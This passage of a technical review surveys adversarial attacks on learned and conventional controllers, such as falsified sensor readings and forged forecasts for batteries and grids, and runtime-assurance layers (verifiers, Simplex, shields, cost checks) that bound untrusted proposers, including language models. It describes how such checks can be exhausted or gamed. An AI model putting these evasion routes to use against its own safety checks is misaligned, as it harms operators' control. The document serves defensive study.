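Alizadeh and colleagues tested two traffic controllers on a 12-node network. LMTE uses a language model, and Teal was built with reinforcement learning. Both scored above 99.5% on ordinary test data. The gaps below are again shares of total link capacity.

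| Controller | Gap without workload limits | Gap with workload limits |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

For LMTE, the limits kept each demand no larger than the largest in the training data, and the total no larger than the highest total there. Most of its unrestricted gap therefore came from traffic heavier than any it had trained on. An operator who can rule out such traffic faces a much smaller gap, though 15.4% is still far more than one would expect from the test score.

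The second task was to choose which jobs run on a cluster of 200 graphics processors. On the test set, a language model trained for this task never fell more than 4 units of throughput short of the optimum. LENS found inputs with a shortfall of more than 100 units, even though those inputs had to stay close to the training examples. The test set therefore missed much larger shortfalls, but these figures don't show what share of the cluster's work was lost.

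A search of this kind cannot prove that it has found the worst input. For demand pinning, its result can be checked against MetaOpt, which analyses the algorithm's internal workings. LENS eventually reached the same gap as MetaOpt, while the best of the simpler black-box searches found a gap 7.3 times smaller in the same time as LENS. No such comparison exists for the language-model controllers, so their worst cases may exceed the published figures, even though those are the largest of five runs.

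The search is also slow because each trial requires running both the controller and the optimal solver. Measuring the gap only at every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times faster, but the gap it found was 13% smaller.

### Attackers that respond step by step

LENS prepares an input in advance, but a trained attacker can also watch the controller at work and choose each new condition in response. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of attacker against congestion controllers, which decide how much data a computer may have in transit on a network. These controllers can leave bandwidth unused if they are too cautious or cause queues if they are too aggressive.

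A separate attacker was trained against each of six controllers. Two of the controllers, Orca and Canopy, are learned, and the other four follow rules written by engineers. At each step, the attacker observes the network and sets the next bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. The controller's measurements remain accurate.

The attacker's reward rises when the controller's utilisation (the share of available bandwidth it uses) falls, so cutting the bandwidth does not by itself raise the reward. The reward also includes a penalty for making queues shorter than normal, because a controller that merely trades speed for shorter queues isn't performing badly.

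An attacker with no further limits switched the bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. Any controller would do badly on such a connection, so the result is weak evidence about a particular one. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues then capped the average change per step at 48 megabits per second, still a loose limit at about half the full range. The table gives utilisation in percent. The random traces obey the same cap.

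| Controller | Random traces | Trace from its own attacker | Worst trace from any attacker | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 12.1 |
| TCP Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| TCP Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 18.8 |
| TCP LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 | 29.6 |

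Learned controllers are evidently not always weaker than conventional ones. Similarly, when delay measurements were falsified with errors of up to 50%, the learned controllers Canopy and Orca lost about 3 points and 8 points, while two conventional controllers lost 10 and 15.

The lead is less clear when each controller faces only the attacker trained against it. In that comparison, Cubic lost 7.7 points, Orca 10.1 and TCP LP 10.2. For four of the six controllers, the most damaging trace came from an attacker trained against a different controller. Training evidently did not find the worst case, so these drops are also lower bounds on the worst-case losses.

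TCP LP shows why a rule can be the weaker design. It interprets growing delay as congestion and sharply reduces the amount of data in transit. The attacker raised and lowered the bandwidth in cycles. A queue built up over several cycles and triggered the reduction, and the next cycle interrupted the recovery. Orca used about 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace, so the conditions were not hard for every controller, which the subtraction in the cost gap is meant to establish.

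Attack traces can also be used for training. After Orca was trained further with attack traces making up one in five of its traces, its utilisation on the attack trace designed for it rose from 85.5% to 91.7%. An attacker newly trained against this version might find another weakness. On one set of ordinary traces, queueing delays increased from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

### Trained attackers on batteries

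Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues (2020) tried the same method early on in energy, in *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*. They simulated a microgrid, a small local power system, with a solar panel, a battery and three houses. The controller was an ordinary optimiser that planned 24 hours ahead from exact forecasts. The attacker could change only the reported battery charge, and its reward was the resulting electricity cost.

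The attacker learned to report a battery charge close to the lowest permitted level, the same method as the false meter readings in the four-hour example. The controller therefore kept energy in the battery and bought electricity from the grid. Over 48 hours, the bill rose by between 14% and 348%, depending on how full the battery was at the start. When the reported charge had to stay within 5% of the true charge, the bill rose by between 9% and 36%.

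The 348% increase in the bill, from \$1.06 to \$4.75, overstates the harm because the battery was still full at the end and the calculation leaves out the value of that energy. Neal and colleagues also used the same 48 hours of data for training and testing, so the attacker may have learned those two days rather than a general method.

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked learned battery controllers in a simulated building. They trained a policy on the negative of the controller's reward to pick the worst action at every step. With access to the controller's parameters, they then looked for sensor errors that would make the controller take that action. Electricity consumption rose from 0.88 to 3.27 times that of the building without a learned controller.

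That attack would be easy to notice because it changed temperature readings by several degrees at every step. Smaller errors, chosen only to make the controller act differently, changed about 99% of its choices, but consumption rose only to 0.91–0.93 because charging slightly more or less than planned has little effect on it.

Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore tried to reverse the controller's action, turning charging into discharging or vice versa. With errors of at most 0.05 on a normalised scale, this attack raised consumption to 1.24 for a controller with continuous actions, compared with 1.02 for an attack without that aim. Consumption reached only 0.96 for a controller that chose from 20 fixed actions. The two controllers used different learning algorithms, which could explain part of this difference, but fixed actions also cut the effect by about three-quarters when the algorithm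 was the same.

### Forged forecasts

Many energy controllers rely on forecasts from outside, and an attacker may find these easier to alter than the operator's own meters. For one class of controller, Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, derived the most expensive forgery exactly. The controller is not learned. Its system is linear, its costs are quadratic and it has no hard limits. If $e$ lists the errors added to the demand forecast hour by hour, the excess cost is

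$$\Delta J = e^{\top}\Psi e,$$

where the matrix $\Psi$ depends only on the system's dynamics and the cost weights. Suppose the overall size of the error, $\|e\|_2$, may not exceed $\delta$. The worst error then points along the leading eigenvector of $\Psi$, the direction in which errors cost most, and the excess cost is $\delta^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. The attacker needs to know the system but not the real demand or the battery's current charge. Doubling the error quadruples the damage.

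On hourly demand data from a US utility, the average cost rose by 85% at $\delta = 2$, 1,000% at $\delta = 7$ and 8,500% at $\delta = 20$. This cost is a penalty for straying from a half-full battery and for any charging or discharging, not an electricity bill, and a real battery's limits would probably have capped it. In further tests, Li, Topcu and Chinchali tried to push the controller towards its limits instead, and the forgeries that pushed it hardest were not the ones that raised the cost most.

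More recent work restricts the attacker to plausible data and measures the harm in money, and its results are much less dramatic. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. The attacker had full access to the parameters of a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices, and altered the network's inputs. Kortmann and Cramer removed impossible values such as solar power at night. One of their attacks pushed the forecast towards a mirror image of the day's prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap.

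When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of what they had gained by shifting production. The direction of the errors mattered as well as their size, as the battery example shows. Adding 0.30 to every hour's forecast price would leave the best plan unchanged. Adding 0.30 in the first two hours and subtracting it in the last two would reverse the order of the prices. A planner that trusted this forecast would discharge 1 kWh in every hour and pay 4.20 instead of 2.40. The errors are equally large in both cases, and every action is feasible.

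### When a false forecast makes the schedule infeasible

When an operator schedules power plants using a demand forecast, the direction of the forecast error can decide whether the operator pays too much or runs short of power. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked neural networks that forecast Swiss electricity demand using temperature forecasts from an online weather service. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F. It did not know the network's parameters, so it either queried the network or trained a substitute on historical data. The attacks raised the average forecast error from less than 2% to between 9% and 13%.

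If the forecast is too high, the operator switches on unneeded plants. On some days, this added four to five times the normal cost of an hour's operation. If the forecast is too low, too few plants are running to meet demand, and the operator has to disconnect some customers. Over ten weeks of data, this happened on 27% of days when the attacker used a substitute network and on 31% when it used queries.

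The schedule's reserve was too small for errors of this kind. It was 3% of the forecast, or less than 300 megawatts for a typical Swiss load, while the altered temperatures could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts.

Such a schedule breaks no limit, because the plants can meet the demand in the false forecast. The problem arises the next day, when the operator in the simulation can use only the plants already scheduled. Emptying the battery too early in the four-hour example causes the same kind of problem.

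The failure can also occur when there are enough power plants. In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) simulated a network with 14 connection points and a total capacity of more than 1.5 times the yearly peak. With accurate forecasts, no customers lost power. An attacker who knew the network's layout and could change the temperature data by 5 °F caused disconnections on more than 100 of 122 days. Falsifying the demand forecast for a single connection point was enough to cause disconnections on more than 40 of those days.

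*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) applies such attacks to the restoration of power in local grids. The attacker can query the forecasting model but does not know its algorithm or parameters. According to the paper, cloud forecasting services make such queries easier.

In the 2019 experiments, the scheduler was an ordinary optimiser with the plants' limits written in as constraints. The constraints did not prevent the disconnections, because one of them required supply to match a demand figure that the attacker had chosen.

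## How a fixed verifier blocks forbidden actions

An attacker who writes the proposed actions does not need to falsify readings or forecasts. But as long as the readings and forecasts remain accurate, a separate program can simulate each action before it reaches the hardware and block any that would break a limit. Zhou and colleagues built their system around such a program, the verifier.

### One decision from proposal to action

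The verifier needs the current state, the transition rule and the hard limits. The proposal source submits a list of actions, usually four in the battery tests. The verifier calculates what the first action would do and compares the result with the limits. If the action passes, the verifier checks the second action from the new state. It stops at the first action that breaks a limit and discards the rest of the list.

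In the four-hour battery example, suppose the source proposes charge 2, charge 3, discharge 4, discharge 4.

| Hour | Proposed action | Stored energy afterwards (kWh) | Import (kWh) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charge 2 | 6 | 4 | passes |
| 2 | charge 3 | 9 | 5 | fails, battery holds only 8 |
| 3 | discharge 4 | | | discarded |
| 4 | discharge 4 | | | discarded |

Only the first action is left, and the system executes it if it passes the cost check. When several actions pass the verifier, the system executes the longest prefix that passes the cost check. The source then submits a new proposal for the battery's current state.

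If nothing passes both checks or the source gives no usable answer, the fallback solver supplies a single action, which the verifier also checks before the system executes it. In the tests with language models, a small program extracted the list of actions from each answer, and the system used the fallback solver whenever the program could not extract a list.

Earlier decisions can affect whether an action is feasible. In unit commitment, a power plant may have to run for a minimum time after it starts and stay off for a minimum time after it stops. The state must therefore record which plants cannot switch yet, or the verifier would accept schedules that the plants cannot follow.

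### Why no violation gets through

Every executed action comes either from an accepted prefix or from the fallback solver. The verifier has approved each action in an accepted prefix, so these are feasible. Zhou and colleagues assume that the solver can return a feasible action that the verifier admits in every reachable state. The verifier checks the solver's actions too, so no infeasible action is ever executed.

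This argument holds however the source arrived at its proposal, whether the source is a simple rule, a language model or an attacker who knows the whole system. An attacker can force the system to call the solver at every step by proposing only infeasible actions, which slows the system but breaks no limit.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the same idea with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A small trusted component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person does the first sorting. The check is much simpler than the fast program because it only goes through the list once.

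The fast program could defeat this arrangement by altering the check or by using up the computer's processing time. Sha therefore requires that faults in the untrusted part cannot corrupt the trusted part, and that the trusted part always runs on time. In the sorting example, the two programs run in separate virtual machines.

Zhou and colleagues assume this separation. Their best-informed attackers know the verifier, the cost check and the solver, and can propose anything, but cannot modify those parts. The experiments therefore do not test whether a real installation would prevent an intruder from modifying them.

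Keeping the verifier outside the controller also makes the controller easier to replace. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when the controller changes, and that a more complex controller does not make the proof harder.

### Why a learned score is a poor substitute

Engineers could save a component by letting the critic, or another learned score, decide which actions are feasible. Zhou and colleagues give a short counterexample. Suppose an action is feasible if its true score is at least $\theta$, and the learned estimate of the score can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Take an infeasible action with a true score of $\theta - \delta$, where $0 < \delta < \varepsilon$. Its estimated score can be as high as

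$$\theta - \delta + \varepsilon > \theta,$$

so the learned check may admit it. An exact check rejects it however small $\delta$ is.

In the battery example, the score could be the unused capacity of the grid connection, with a threshold of zero. Charging 3.2 kWh in hour one requires importing 5.2 kWh, so the true score is −0.2. An estimate that is off by 0.3 could be +0.1, which would let the action pass. An ordinary controller may rarely propose an action so close to the limit, but an attacker can search for one. Further training may reduce the error, but some forbidden actions near the limit could still pass unless the error disappears.

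The counterexample applies only to scores without a safety margin. A check could accept only actions with an estimated score of at least 0.3. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.3, every accepted action is feasible. But the check might then reject any action that imports more than 4.4 kWh, although the connection can deliver 5 kWh. It is also hard to prove that a learned score's error stays within a given limit, especially when an attacker chooses the inputs.

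Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the estimated cost-to-go out of the feasibility check. Errors in that estimate can make the system accept high-cost actions but cannot make it violate the hard limits. Engineers can therefore retrain the estimator without risking a violation.

### Feasible steps into a dead end

Even an exact check of every action can fail if it covers only the current step's limits. In the battery example, the house uses 2 kWh in each of the first two hours. If the source proposes drawing all of it from the battery, the stored energy falls from 4 kWh to 2 and then to 0, the house imports nothing, and both actions pass the check. In hour three the house needs 6 kWh, but the battery is empty and the connection delivers only 5. The fallback solver cannot find a feasible action because none exists.

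Simulating a longer plan does not solve this problem by itself. The verifier would detect that the third action fails, but the first two would still form a feasible prefix. The cost check might reject that prefix if the estimated cost-to-go for an empty battery were very high, but safety would then depend on an estimate again.

Checking that the next hour has a feasible action is also not enough. If the battery supplies 2 kWh in hour one and 1 kWh in hour two, it still has the 1 kWh that hour three requires. But it is then empty in hour four, when the house again needs 1 kWh more than the connection can deliver.

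Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that satisfy the limits now and states from which the system can go on satisfying them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. If the car moves at speed $v$ and can slow down at a rate of at most $a$, its distance $d$ from the wall must satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some choice of actions can keep the system within its limits forever.

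We can find the battery's safe states by working backwards. Hours three and four each require at least 1 kWh from the battery, so it must hold at least 2 kWh when hour three begins. Any charge is enough at the start of hour two, because the house can import 3 kWh more than it uses in that hour. A verifier that required 2 kWh at the end of hour two would accept the first discharge of 2 kWh and reject the second.

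### Backup plans and safe end states

This calculation is easy for one battery over four hours, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such methods generally scale badly to complex systems. The sets they produce can also be much smaller than the true set of safe states. A common alternative is to keep one known safe fallback available at all times.

This requires a backup controller, often a simple rule, and a safe terminal set, meaning states in which some known controller can keep the system forever. A car can stop at the side of the road, an aircraft can fly in circles and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Let $C$ contain the states that satisfy the limits, let $C_b$ be the terminal set, and let $\phi_b(t; s)$ be the state after the backup controller has run for $t$ steps from $s$. The verifier treats $s$ as safe if

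$$\phi_b(t; s) \in C \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, T, \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_b(T; s) \in C_b.$$

The backup controller's actions must also be feasible. Simulating $T$ steps then establishes safety for all later time, because the system can stay in the terminal set after that.

In the battery example, the backup rule could leave the battery idle in the first two hours and discharge 1 kWh in each of the last two. After a first discharge of 2 kWh, the battery would still hold the 2 kWh this plan requires, so the verifier allows it. A second discharge of 2 kWh would make the plan impossible, so the verifier rejects it. The plan found one hour earlier still works, so the system always has a feasible action after a rejection.

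If the same four hours kept repeating, the plan would also have to end in a state from which the next cycle is manageable. Any final charge would work here, because the two cheap hours give enough time to store 2 kWh.

The system of Zhou and colleagues has no separate backup plan or terminal set. It relies instead on their assumption about the solver, which is that a feasible action exists in every reachable state. The reachable states include every state that accepted proposals can lead to, so the assumption also depends on which actions the verifier accepts. In the battery example, the assumption is false if the verifier checks only each hour's limits. It would be true if the connection could deliver 6 kWh, because leaving the battery idle would then always be feasible.

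An operator therefore has to justify the assumption for each system. This may be harder in unit commitment, where a plant that switches off at the wrong moment may be unable to restart before demand peaks. Tests without violations support the assumption only for the states they reached.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have placed trusted safety layers around untrusted controllers since at least the 1990s. The designs differ mainly in which components they assume are correct and in what happens after the safety layer rejects an action.

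| Design | Trusted parts | What the check establishes | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Decision module, baseline controller, system model | The baseline controller can still keep the system safe after the next action | The baseline controller takes over |
| Black-box Simplex | Decision module, system model | A whole sequence of commands is safe, including the time after it ends | The system follows the last sequence that passed |
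| Shield | Shield, model of the transitions that matter for safety | The action satisfies a safety rule, or keeps the risk below a threshold | The shield removes or replaces the action |
| Predictive safety filter | System model, optimiser, terminal set and its controller | A backup plan that begins with the action reaches the terminal set | The filter makes the smallest safe change or follows an earlier plan |
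| Zhou and colleagues | Verifier, cost check, fallback solver | Each action in the prefix is feasible, and the prefix is cheap enough | The solver supplies one action |

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade factory software without risking a shutdown. A new, complex controller runs alongside a simple, trusted one. The two run in separate areas of memory, and the trusted controller can have priority on the processor so that a faulty program cannot use up all the computing time. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to insert any bug into the program balancing an upright pendulum.

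*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual test for switching between the two controllers. The recoverable region contains the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. For a rover whose baseline controller brakes, these are the states in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module can simulate the next action and switch to the baseline controller if that action would take the rover outside this region. Looking one step ahead is enough because the module checks that the next state is recoverable, not only that it is within the limits.

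In the traditional version, the baseline controller then stays in charge permanently. Phan and colleagues return control to the neural network when it is safe, and retrain the network in the meantime. Retraining does not weaken the guarantee, because the decision module and the baseline controller stay the same.

Aviation has used similar arrangements for decades. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose modern flight controller should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older Boeing 747, can handle. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that protects F-16 fighters from human pilots' errors. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

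Researchers still propose this design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language models and similar systems. A verified controller would take over when a monitor detected unsafe behaviour.

### Simplex without a trusted backup controller

A baseline controller that can handle every emergency may be too complex to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a design whose safety doesn't depend on the baseline controller being correct. Before each step, the main controller proposes an action, and the baseline controller extends it into a sequence that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system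 would stay safe throughout and forever afterwards. If the module rejects the sequence or the calculation takes too long, the system continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

The proof is by induction. The system begins with a safe stored sequence. At each step, the decision module either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with another safe one, so the system always has a safe one to follow. Mehmood and colleagues therefore need only a safe sequence at the start and a correct model of the system, whereas Zhou and colleagues have to assume that a feasible action will be available in every state.

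Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle without colliding. The baseline controller used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. In the test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks flew alone. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, more than the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while adding the module kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

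The proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new sequence. In the first sequence the aircraft flew in circles, so with such a module they would have kept circling safely and never reached the other side. The system's usefulness depends on how often the controllers propose sequences that pass.

When the current state or the model is uncertain, the decision module has to check every state the system could reach. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots, but Mehmood and colleagues note that how practical the method is depends on how fast such calculations run.

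### Shields and uncertain transitions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied a related idea, a shield that blocks a controller's unsafe actions both during training and in later use. The shield can restrict the controller to permitted actions or replace a forbidden action with a safe one.

A controller trained behind such a filter may come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum in two ways. In the first, a filter replaced every action from which the baseline controller could not recover, and the controller in training learned from the replacement. In the second, the controller in training received a penalty for such an action, and the run ended safely. When tested without the filter, the controllers trained with it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties proposed none.

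Many shields rely on known probabilities for what each action will do, but engineers often have to estimate these from data, and the estimates may be too optimistic. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a range for each probability and builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The "adversary" in its mathematics chooses the probabilities, not the controller's actions.

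The robust shield keeps a risk budget, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. Suppose 5% remains. An action leads to a dangerous state with a probability between 10% and 20%, and otherwise to a completely safe one. From the dangerous state, even the best policy fails 30% of the time. A shield that used the middle estimate of 15% would calculate a risk of 4.5% and permit the action. The robust shield uses the worst case, 20% × 30% = 6%, so it does not let the controller choose the action with certainty. It can still permit a random choice that takes the action with probability 5/6 and a riskless one otherwise, because the worst-case risk is then 5%.

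Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that a controller that has followed the shield's rules so far can always keep following them, wherever the probabilities fall within their ranges. Their shield therefore cannot lead the controller into a state where every choice would exceed the risk budget.

This guarantee differs from that of Zhou and colleagues in that violations can still occur, but with high confidence their probability stays below a chosen threshold. In experiments on media streaming and two kinds of game, shields based on single estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. The robust shields met it but reduced reward somewhat, and in one game the smallest samples were too small to build one. Each measurement used only 15 episodes per training run, too few to reveal rare violations, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

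### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter looks for a new backup plan whenever the controller proposes an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the search as an optimisation problem. If $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $A$ the set of permitted actions and $N$ the length of the plan, the filter solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_{\text{prop}} - a_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i),\quad s_i \in C,\quad a_i \in A,\quad s_N \in C_b.$$

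The filter then executes only $a_0$. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible. Suppose the battery in the example holds 2 kWh at the start of hour two and the source proposes to discharge all of it. The filter would leave the battery idle, because any discharge would cause a shortage later.

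Sometimes the filter finds no new full-length plan, even though it found one at the previous step. It then continues towards the terminal set with a shorter plan. The earlier solution guarantees that this shorter plan exists. Once the system reaches the terminal set, the terminal controller can take over.

This argument requires an accurate model of the system. For an uncertain model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits to leave room for prediction errors, and guarantee safety with a chosen probability. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that can relax the limits at a penalty, so it always has a solution. This solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, but the system may exceed its limits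 on the way.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a filter could serve as their verifier or fallback solver. It could supply the backup plan that their system lacks, but it solves an optimisation problem for every action, and they designed their system to avoid frequent solves. If a simple backup rule is available, it would take less computation to simulate that rule from the end of each prefix and reject the prefix if the rule fails.

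## How a cost check limits permitted but expensive actions

In the four-hour battery example, the worst feasible plan discharges only 1 kWh in each expensive hour and doubles the bill from 2.40 to 4.80. A verifier that checks only feasibility accepts this plan. The cost check of Zhou and colleagues is meant to catch such plans.

### The acceptance rule

Suppose the system is in state $s_t$ and the first $k$ actions of a proposal are feasible. The cost check accepts this prefix if

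$$g_k + \hat V(s_{t+k}) \le \tau\,|\hat V(s_t)| + \hat V(s_t).$$

Here $g_k$ is the total stage cost of the $k$ actions, taken from the verifier's simulation, and $s_{t+k}$ is the state after them. $V(s)$ is the cost-to-go from state $s$ if the fallback solver chooses every remaining action, and $\hat V(s)$ is a quick estimate of it. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how much extra cost the check allows, as a fraction of the current estimate. The absolute value keeps this allowance from becoming negative when the estimate is negative.

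The left side is the estimated cost of executing the prefix and then using the solver for the rest of the day. The right side is the estimated cost of using the solver from now on, plus the allowance.

A check on immediate costs alone would favour the wrong actions. Leaving the battery idle in hour one costs 0.20, while charging 2 kWh costs 0.40. But the idle battery can reach only 7 kWh by hour three, which makes the cost-to-go 2.50 instead of 2.00. Idling therefore costs 2.70 in total, and charging costs 2.40.

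### The worst battery plan under the rule

Assume the estimates are exact and $\tau = 0.04$. At the start of hour one, the cost-to-go is 2.40, so the limit is 2.40 × 1.04 = 2.496. The source submits the worst feasible plan.

| Prefix | Cost of prefix | Cost-to-go afterwards | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 | passes |
| Hours 1–2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | passes |
| Hours 1–3 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 3.60 | fails |
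| Hours 1–4 | 4.80 | 0 | 4.80 | fails |

The system executes the first two actions, which match the best plan. At the start of hour three the battery is full, the cost-to-go is 1.60 and the limit is 1.664. The source again proposes discharging 1 kWh. That would cost 2.00 and leave a cost-to-go of 0.80, and the sum of 2.80 exceeds the limit. The solver takes over and discharges 4 kWh for 0.80. The same happens in hour four, and the total stays at 2.40.

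A more careful attacker would stay just inside the tolerance. Discharging 3.84 kWh in hour three costs 0.864 and leaves a cost-to-go of 0.80, for a total of exactly 1.664, which is 0.064 more than necessary.

### From one prefix to a whole day

The rule judges one prefix at a time, but an operator wants to know how much the day can cost. Call each accepted prefix, once executed, an accepted segment. If segment $i$ runs from state $s_i$ to state $s_{i+1}$ at cost $g_i$, and the estimates are exact, the rule guarantees that

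$$g_i \le V(s_i) - V(s_{i+1}) + \tau\,|V(s_i)|.$$

When the solver supplies an action instead, the cost of that action equals the fall in the cost-to-go, because $V$ is by definition the cost of following the solver. Now add up the costs of all segments and solver actions. Each intermediate cost-to-go appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The first is the solver's cost for the whole day, $J_F$, and the last is zero. The excess cost is therefore at most

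$$J - J_F \le \tau \sum_{i \in \mathcal A} |V(s_i)|,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of accepted segments. Zhou and colleagues add a further term for solvers that plan over a different horizon from the one that $V$ assumes, because their actions can cost more than the fall in $V$.

The bound limits only the excess over the solver, so a day within it may still be expensive if the solver plans badly.

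In practice, the system has to use estimates, since computing $V$ exactly would require the solver runs that it is trying to avoid. Suppose every estimate at the start or end of an accepted segment is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. An estimate that is too high at the start raises the limit by $\varepsilon$ and the allowance by $\tau\varepsilon$. An estimate that is too low at the end makes the prefix look $\varepsilon$ cheaper than it is. Each segment can therefore cost an extra $(2+\tau)\varepsilon$, and the bound becomes

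$$J - J_F \le \tau \sum_{i \in \mathcal A} |V(s_i)| + (2+\tau)\,\varepsilon\,|\mathcal A|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of accepted segments. The error counts once per segment, however many actions the segment contains, because the rule uses estimates only at the two ends. The costs in between come from the simulation.

The rule would accept a 1 kWh discharge in hour three only if estimation errors made up the difference between 2.80 and 1.664. This requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.136 / 2.04, or about 0.56, more than a third of the true cost-to-go at that moment.

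The error term is too cautious when one accepted segment directly follows another. If the estimate is too low at the end of the first, it is also too low at the start of the second, where it makes the limit stricter. These errors cancel, apart from the small $\tau\varepsilon$ part. They don't cancel when a solver action comes between the segments, which a source can cause by making every second proposal infeasible.

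### Short segments loosen the bound

Each segment gets a new allowance, so a day split into many short segments can cost more than a day with a few long ones. Suppose the cost-to-go falls linearly over 24 hours, from $J_F$ to zero, and $M$ accepted segments of equal length fill the day. The costs-to-go at the starts of the segments then add up to $J_F(M+1)/2$, so the tolerance permits a regret of $\tau(M+1)/2$. The table uses $\tau = 0.04$, and its last column assumes an estimation error of 1% of the day's cost.

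| Accepted segments | Regret permitted by the tolerance | Further regret permitted by estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 segments of 4 hours | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 12 segments of 2 hours | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 24 segments of 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.49 |

A tolerance of 4% can thus permit a bill 50% above the solver's, even with perfect estimates. These figures are upper limits calculated from an invented cost curve, not measurements. To reach them, an attacker would have to find actions that use up the allowance in every segment.

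The proposal source can influence the number of segments. If it proposes an acceptable action followed by an infeasible one, the verifier discards everything after the first action and the segment lasts one hour. The number also varies without an attacker. In 50 unit-commitment runs, a simple rule that kept the current plants running produced 102 accepted segments covering 1,526 steps. A language model, Qwen3-8B, produced 316 segments covering 1,543 steps, even though its larger tolerance (0.15 instead of 0.04) should have made its segments longer.

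A limit on the running total would remove this weakness. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose one in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*. Their method requires that in every round $h$

$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + hb,$$

where $J_h$ is the cost so far, $J_h^{\dagger}$ is what a trusted policy would have spent by then, and $\lambda$ and $b$ set the allowance. Splitting the day differently gains an attacker nothing. The difficulty is that the trusted policy is not actually running, so nobody can observe its costs. Yang and colleagues get around this by assuming known limits on how sharply costs and states respond to changes in the actions, and on how far the trusted policy lets a disturbance spread.

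The battery system could keep a running total more easily, because it already estimates the solver's cost-to-go. If $C$ is the cost so far, it could accept a prefix only when

$$C + g_k + \hat V(s_{t+k}) \le (1+\tau)\,V(s_0).$$

With accurate forecasts, one solver run at the start of the day would supply $V(s_0)$. The day's excess would then be at most $\tau J_F$ plus one estimation error, regardless of the number of segments. An attacker could still use up the allowance early. After that, the check would pass only prefixes whose estimated cost was no higher than that of the solver's own plan, and the system would become slower.

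### Estimating the cost-to-go

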